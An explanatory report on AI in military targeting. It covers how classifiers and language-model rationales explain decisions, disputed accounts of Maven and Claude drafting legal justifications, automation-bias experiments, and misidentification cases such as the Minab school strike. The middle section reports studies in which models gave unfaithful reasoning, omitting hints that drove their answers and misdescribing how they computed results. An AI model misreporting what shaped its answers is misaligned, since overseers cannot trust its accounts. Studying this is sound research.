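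One way to apply the idea to images is to make the classifier identify features before it assigns a label. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect features that people had marked in the training pictures, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A second stage computed the label from the detected features alone.

Suppose such a system adds 3 points for tracks, 3 for a turret and 2 for a barrel, and outputs "tank" at 7 or more. Given a tracked excavator, it correctly detects the tracks but mistakes the rotating cab for a turret and the digging arm for a barrel, so the total is 8 and the label is "tank". An analyst who reads the list of detected features can see that the "barrel" is a digging arm and delete that feature, which lowers the total to 6 and removes the label. A heat map over the arm would have given the analyst much less information.

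The list is only as reliable as the detectors that produce it, which are image classifiers that can themselves learn shortcuts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the features in such networks did not correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures. A network could, for instance, report a turret because of the mud around the vehicle. In another design, the classifier assigns the label directly and a separate program lists features afterwards, so deleting "barrel" from the list would not change the label.

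### Written rationales

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. In the simplest arrangement, a classifier assigns the label, and the language model then receives the picture and the label and is asked to explain the label. For the truck with the pipes, it might write that the vehicle carries several parallel cylinders of uniform diameter, consistent with a multiple rocket launcher. The sentence is fluent and may be accurate in every detail, but the language model wrote it without any information about the classifier's calculations.

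Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a related argument about language models that give reasons for human decisions. A rationale that readers find plausible is evidence that the model can write plausible rationales, but not that it has identified what caused the decision. Wang suggests comparing the model with a mere narrator, which is told the outcome and asked for reasons, and testing what happens when the outcomes are withheld or swapped. In the truck example, engineers could tell the language model that the classifier's label was "pipe carrier". If it then writes an equally convincing paragraph about pipes, its paragraph about rockets was not evidence that the truck carried rockets. Wang notes that people also give convincing reasons for choices that experimenters have secretly switched.

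If the language model writes a convincing rationale for all 244 vehicles that the launcher classifier flagged, the chance that any one of them is a launcher is still 18%. A convincing rationale could raise that figure only if the model wrote one more often for launchers than for other vehicles.

A language model can add evidence if it searches delivery records and patrol reports without seeing the label and can reject a vehicle as a target. Suppose it rejects 60% of the 199 harmless vehicles and 10% of the 45 launchers. On average, 79.6 harmless vehicles and 40.5 launchers remain, and the chance that a remaining vehicle is a launcher rises to 34%. The improvement comes from the records and the model's ability to reject targets, and doesn't depend on how well it writes.

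Vision-language models can also assign the label themselves and write out their reasoning first. This reasoning looks more like an account of how the model chose the label, so researchers have tested whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the label.

In an early test, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues preceded each question with worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models began to choose "(A)" even when it was wrong. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

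Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to a question, such as a note giving a professor's opinion, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so a long explanation is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

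A model can give reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, even when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was larger than Y, and then whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes both times, with a coherent argument for each. GPT-4o mini did so on 13% of the pairs, and the best model tested did so on 0.04%.

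The result closest to target identification comes from *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025), which tested vision-language models with misleading cues, some in the text of the question and others in the image. Even models trained for reasoning rarely mentioned the subtle cues in the image. A vision-language model that relied on the ground around a truck to identify it might therefore cite the truck's tubes instead.

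*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model can misdescribe the way it reached an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal calculations estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. It had learned to describe addition differently from how it had learned to do it.

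Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to work out. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports that the models' use of these hints almost always showed in their reasoning. This seldom applies to labelling a vehicle, though, because a model can usually recognise a truck without written reasoning. The percentages in all these studies are also out of date, because developers have replaced most of the models tested.

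### Did Maven draft legal justifications?

In March 2026, Military Times reported that the Maven Smart System used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets in the war with Iran and to draft legal justifications for each strike. The article gives no source for the claim about legal drafting.

Booth and Milmo (2026) made an earlier, weaker version of the claim in the Guardian article *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, writing that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike". They named no source either, and they did not attribute this function to Claude. Their claim is weaker because software that evaluates legal grounds can report that there are none, while software instructed to draft a justification will normally produce one.

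Other outlets disagree about where the story came from. Blake (2026), in *Claude AI has selected over 1,000 targets in the US-Israeli war*, credits the Washington Post with reporting that Claude's target lists included weapons recommendations and automated legal justifications. The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes only the details about targets, coordinates and ranking to the Post, and those about weapons and legal grounds to the Guardian. Blake may have merged the two reports. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using AI to evaluate whether targeting was legal. These repetitions do not count as separate confirmations.

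More is known about what language models do in Maven generally. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation and describes tools for asking questions about uploaded documents, building assistants and searching for patterns in large numbers of detections. The only legal function it mentions is a library of policies on sharing intelligence with foreign partners, which is unrelated to whether a strike is lawful. The documentation does not list every capability, so a drafting tool could exist without being listed.

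Claude's part in choosing targets is also disputed. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites several people familiar with American operations who said tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps users work with Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. In the planning process it describes, a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes. As of 5 March, the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

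Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, Lyngaas reports. This could be true even if software drafts the legal memo the human reads. Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

The report that the system drafted legal justifications is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The Pentagon said in September 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, but other companies' models could do the same work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply their technology for classified networks, according to CSIS.

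The value of any such draft would depend on the target file. If a file wrongly describes a school as part of a naval base, a language model can apply the definition of a military objective correctly and still conclude that an attack is lawful. A lawyer who relied on the same file would reach the same conclusion, but a lawyer can also ask the intelligence staff when anyone last checked the site. A finished draft gives the lawyer less reason to ask.

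### Trusting a tested record

People trust many instruments they can't explain, because somebody has tested them. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power set out the grounds for this kind of trust in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and Britain's Ministry of Defence requires one for its equipment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Under this guidance, engineers defend each step from the choice of training data to the system's behaviour in service.

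Suppose an army combines the launcher classifier with radar and intercepted signals, and wants to rely on the result. An assurance case for the combined system might contain the following (the figures are invented for this example).

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 95% of the vehicles that the system flags are rocket launchers |
| Evidence | Patrols inspected 300 flagged vehicles and found that 294 were launchers |
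| Argument | Staff chose the 300 at random, and the patrols judged each vehicle without seeing its score, so the result should hold for other flagged vehicles in the same conditions |
| Conditions of use | Daylight, dry weather, main roads in one province, a camera looking down at 30 to 50 degrees, and about one launcher in every 200 vehicles |

The patrols found launchers in 98% of their 300 inspections, so the army can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 96%, which supports the claim. This evidence comes from inspecting the vehicles, so it doesn't depend on anyone's account of how the software works. The legal question has to be settled separately, because a launcher in a museum would also count as a correct identification.

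An assurance case can itself turn into a rationalisation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

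Too little about Maven is public for outsiders to build such a case. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined the software's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. In a companion article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) adds that there is no evidence that it made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths puts the burden on those who claim that Maven made strikes more precise to publish a fair comparison. The rise doesn't show that the software caused the deaths, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

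Even an excellent record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Suppose the army's usual drone is under repair, and the system flags a truck in pictures that a different drone took from almost directly overhead. All 300 inspections were of vehicles seen at an angle, so the 98% figure does not apply to this truck. The true share from overhead might still be 98%, or far lower.

The US Air Force's experimental targeting program, which was right about 25% of the time, failed after a change of this kind. Major General Simpson told Defense One that its engineers had trained it on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from nearly overhead. An analyst looking at a truck flagged in an overhead picture would need other evidence about that truck, or a new set of inspections from that angle.

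An automatic check of the camera angle would catch that change, but changes that nobody thought to list are harder to catch. If a builder starts laying drains beside the road in spring, trucks carrying pipes become common there, and the system may flag far more of them than the patrols inspected. The light, the weather and the camera angle would all still be within the conditions of use.

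## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

If a builder starts laying drains beside the road and the system begins flagging pipe trucks, the analyst reviewing the alerts may be the first person able to notice the mistake. Armed forces rely heavily on this human review, but it can fail in two ways. Reviewers may accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence (automation bias) or reject its advice despite good reason to follow it (algorithm aversion). Experiments have found both tendencies, sometimes in the same people.

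### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the classifier labels the truck carrying drainage pipes "rocket launcher", and an analyst must approve or reject the label. To correct it, she needs time, information that doesn't come from the classifier, the skill to interpret that information, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Marijan gives a similar list in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* and warns that without such conditions, human judgement risks becoming procedural.

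The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes an imagined decision at 2:47 a.m. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94, and staff from an allied force, whom the commander has never met, have spent 16 hours building the file. Ninety seconds is enough to read a summary of their work but not to check it. An analyst with that deadline couldn't phone the building site. She could only judge whether the picture looked plausible, and it would, because pipes look like tubes.

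Giving an analyst more time helps little if she sees only the classifier's picture, score and heat map, because she will probably still repeat the classifier's mistake. She also has to be good enough at the task to recognise an error, and working with software can erode that skill. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the errors did not fade with unaided practice. An analyst who learns the job from a classifier's suggestions may also learn its mistakes.

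Even an analyst who is certain about the pipes can't help the driver if she can only add a comment to the file. The penalty for refusing can also be informal. If a unit measures success by the number of targets it strikes, each refusal counts against the analyst who made it, and if a launcher she rejected later fires, the decision is easy to trace back to her. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that American and Israeli reviewers formally hold a veto over every recommendation, but that incentives, time pressure and opaque software make real control improbable. The paper relies largely on press reports and other people's analyses, so its account is plausible but doesn't measure the problem.

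In the launcher example, the classifier flagged 45 launchers and 199 harmless vehicles. If analysts with patrol reports confirm 90% of the launchers and reject 80% of the harmless vehicles, about 40 of each remain, and precision rises from 18% to 50%. If hurried analysts approve 95% of both groups, precision stays at 18%. In both cases, every remaining target would be recorded as approved by a person.

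### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people abandon their own judgement in a drone-warfare simulation. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

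In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54%. In the second, 423 online participants reversed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong. Its appearance mattered little, since even a version that gave its answers in a text box produced reversals in 65% of disagreements.

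Switching to the robot's answer can be reasonable. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On those beliefs, the chance that only the robot is right is 0.80 × 0.35, or 0.28, and the chance that only the person is right is 0.65 × 0.20, or 0.13. The robot would then be right in 68% of disagreements. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as more capable than themselves, but they had no evidence for this, and since nobody told them which answers were right, they had little chance to find out otherwise.

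People who had first answered "civilian" were less likely to change their minds than those who had first answered "enemy", which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. It tested memory, and participants could not look at the marked picture again or consult another source. A fielded classifier should also do better than chance. The reversal rates therefore can't be applied to trained analysts, but they show how often people may defer to a machine when they are unsure and have no other information.

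### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment in which participants could check the advice they were given. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, after the participant answered, an AI or a human analyst suggested an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change theirs.

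Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people most prone to over-reliance. But their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it isn't an error rate. The participants also did little better than guessing in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

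Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the visible features, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

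The cadets had scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%, so part of the raw gap could reflect skill. The gap persisted after adjustment for practice scores, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it, because the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and included far more men. The cadets did use useful information about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

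This study is closer to real targeting than Holbrook's simulation because future officers examined visible evidence in a recognisably military task. However, the images were simple, the task carried no serious consequences, and cadets are not experienced analysts. The study also could not detect cases in which a reviewer misses something because the software raised no alert, such as a red cross that the classifier has no category for.

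*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer working relationship, in which 62 US military cadets spent three months in a realistic command-centre simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the civilians' expense, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

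The dilemma had no correct answer and no target to identify, so these changes were not errors. The rates were nearly identical for robot and human advisers, which suggests that some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague. If so, replacing the software with a human analyst would not remove that deference.

### When reviewers should have listened

People can also do harm by overruling a machine. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification, according to Kahn and colleagues.

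In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates the problem. The calculation uses close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it includes rounds where participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

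A person and a machine can do better together if they make different mistakes. Soldiers reportedly miss about 16 in 100 tanks, and Maven misses about 40. If those misses were independent, only about six tanks would be missed by both, so soldiers who searched for themselves and also judged the software's detections correctly could find about 94. Camouflage that hides a tank from both would reduce the benefit.

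*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the advice is wrong. The experiments covered many kinds of work, so they can't establish how well a targeting team would do, but they give no reason to assume that a reviewer always improves on the software.

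### Remedies and their results

One precaution is to ask reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. Participants in the simulated killings, the aircraft tests and the cadets' dilemma did this, and many still changed their minds. None of those experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether judging first reduced the machine's influence.

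*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which matters in a command post where staff can press for a faster interface. Holbrook and colleagues propose trying such methods for life-or-death decisions but did not test them.

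Showing the machine's uncertainty has had mixed results. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Displaying the AI's confidence in each case helped people adjust their trust but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. An analyst who sees a low score knows to look further, but she still needs another source of information to check. If the machine misclassified a truck full of pipes with a score of 0.93, the score would reassure her when she should be suspicious.

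Explanations can make people more likely to accept a machine's mistakes. In a study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Working together improved the results, but adding explanations brought no further gain, because people became more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Heat maps on the drainage pipes could have the same effect. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs prompt people to check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

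Accurate software also makes mistakes harder to catch, because reviewers rarely see one. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. One remedy is to plant known errors among the alerts, with safeguards to prevent any strike based on them.

The closest evidence comes from searches for rare objects. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed far more targets when 1% to 2% of the images contained one than when half did. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback worked, and the improvement carried over to later periods when targets were rare. This suggests that planting errors for reviewers to catch may achieve little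 unless reviewers see enough of them and learn at once what they missed. Planted errors would also let an armed force measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers approve 30 of 40 planted false alerts showing trucks carrying pipes, their approval of a real alert is weak evidence that the alert is correct.

Requiring written reasons is less well tested. The cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues explained their choices in writing after each piece of advice, and about half still followed the first recommendation, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the explanations. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found fewer errors among people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for accuracy is different from filling in a box on a form, particularly if a language model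 can fill it in. Requiring the form only for refusals would even push reviewers towards approval.

The Cove proposes several procedures that nobody appears to have tested in combat. For riskier strikes, a second person would have to approve the AI's recommendation. A legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and units would review strikes afterwards. The legal officer's question would draw attention to the information most likely to expose a mistake. A second approver who reads the same file adds much less, because two people relying on the same information, like two similar classifiers, are likely to make the same mistakes.

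### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but nobody from the Pentagon.

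Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that humans make the lethal decisions. The military also argues that Maven saves time. In a video from March, Lyngaas reports, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems before Maven combined the work. Analysts could use the time this saves to check targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 support staff. Whether saving time and staff protects civilians depends on whether commanders use the savings for checks or for more targets, and on how many of the staff no longer involved used to catch mistakes.

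Some weapons leave no time for review. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor meant to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. But the case for automating that interceptor is strong because, as with Phalanx, the target is a missile. Michael himself said that policy must account for different levels of risk.

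Hegseth's statement is about who makes the decision, while the witnesses were concerned with whether that person can still exercise control at the speed of the software. A commander who approves a target has made a decision, whether it took five seconds or an hour of comparing sources. To answer the witnesses, the Pentagon would need to publish how long its reviewers spend on each target, how many recommendations they reject, and how many known errors they catch.

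## What went wrong in known military misidentifications?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The target had passed several human reviews, and the people who approved it believed it was a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The site had operated openly as a school for years.

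Counts of the dead differ. A Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to parents, teachers and rescuers, also counts at least 156 dead, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

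Most of what is known about the causes of the Iran school strike comes from officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The inquiry began in March, and the officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

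### An entry that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls divided the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The main American target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

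An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the target database, so the note never reached the people who chose the targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry.

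The problem predated this war. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the database.

It is unclear what reviewers saw when they looked at the site. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But imagery of that age in early 2026 would date from about 2019, a year after commercial images showed the pitch and the painted walls. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported or too coarse to show a playground, or perhaps it showed one and nobody recognised it. Newer imagery would correct an outdated view of the site, but if reviewers missed a playground in 2019 imagery, they could miss it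 again.

Planners had little time to recheck the targets. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly beforehand, leaving planners only days to assess and approve the targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from acting quickly on targets that appear in combat, especially when the attacker chooses when to start. The Minab entry had been wrong for years, so staff could have corrected it well before the rush.

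American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Centcom vetted them. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people to do it by 2017.

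Specialists in civilian harm might have caught the error too. A Pentagon strategy launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Centcom's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

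The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. If the reviewers had worked from the target file, they would have started with the same false entry as everyone else. They would have had a good chance of finding the school if they had instead used public maps and recent images to list every school near the base.

A Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates that its operators load before launch. There was no pilot who might have noticed the playground on approach, so any mistake had to be corrected before the missiles left the ship.

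### Maven's part in the strike

Centcom staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and the site was then among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in minutes.

The school's wrong label was already in the database, and Maven carried it forward. None of the published accounts describes a classifier mislabeling the school. The New Indian Express similarly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack a school. It also reports that reviewers' confidence in the military classification stayed high from one stage to the next. As long as each reviewer accepted the same database entry, another approval added little evidence that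 the classification was correct.

Officials have described the role of AI differently over time. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". The same article reports a preliminary Centcom assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among several causes. NDTV goes further and presents it as the main cause.

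The criticism of overreliance on Maven concerns some Centcom staff's expectation that it would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of 1,000 target entries are out of date. If the software checks for outdated entries and catches four, one remains without a warning. If it doesn't check, all five remain. An entry without a warning looks the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know whether the software is checking before she can treat the lack of a warning as evidence that the entry is current.

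Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that military users often come to have a different understanding of a tool's functions from the one in the contract.

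Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more. The denial doesn't settle whether anyone at the company knew of that belief or encouraged it. Palantir has staff with security clearances at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so users could have asked someone nearby. The company reportedly added a check for disqualifying evidence after the strike, which shows that such a check was possible, but not how well it would have worked on the Minab file.

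### Iran Air 655 and the Kabul strike

The American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, but the aircraft was an Airbus climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The people who approved the Minab strike relied on a false record, whereas in this case people misread instruments that were correct.

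Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation and compared the crew's statements with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed that the airliner was transmitting a civilian transponder code and climbing steadily, but one operator had reported a military code and other crew members had called out that it was descending. The operator had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

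The ship's Aegis system received the right code and measured the right altitude, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they say the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew had about seven minutes from take-off to identify it, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The airport also served military aircraft, and the airliner had left late, so it did not match the timetable that a crew member checked. The ship sent many of its radio warnings on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor.

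Fogarty suggested that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The ship's large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which operators had to read from a small display. If someone had read out the altitude twice, several seconds apart, the crew would have heard that the aircraft was climbing.

Expectation also misled the people behind the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Surveillance staff followed one such car for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers loaded into his car held water.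 The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, presented the findings of the official review of the Kabul strike in November 2021. He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily miss it. The strike is sometimes described as an AI error, but Said attributed nothing to faulty software, and Kraus writes that Maven played no part.

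The staff interpreted each stop the car made as further evidence of a plot, so watching it for longer would not necessarily have helped. They needed someone whose job was to look for an innocent explanation. One of the stops was the aid organisation's office, and finding out who worked there would have cast doubt on the whole theory. New York Times reporters established Ahmadi's job and movements within two weeks by interviewing his colleagues and relatives and obtaining security-camera footage.

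### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software classifies objects on its radar by how they fly. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack.

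A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered such missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have, and a jet descending towards an airfield could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly by answering a coded query, had probably failed. The battery also lacked full communications with its headquarters, where staff had a wider view of the air traffic.

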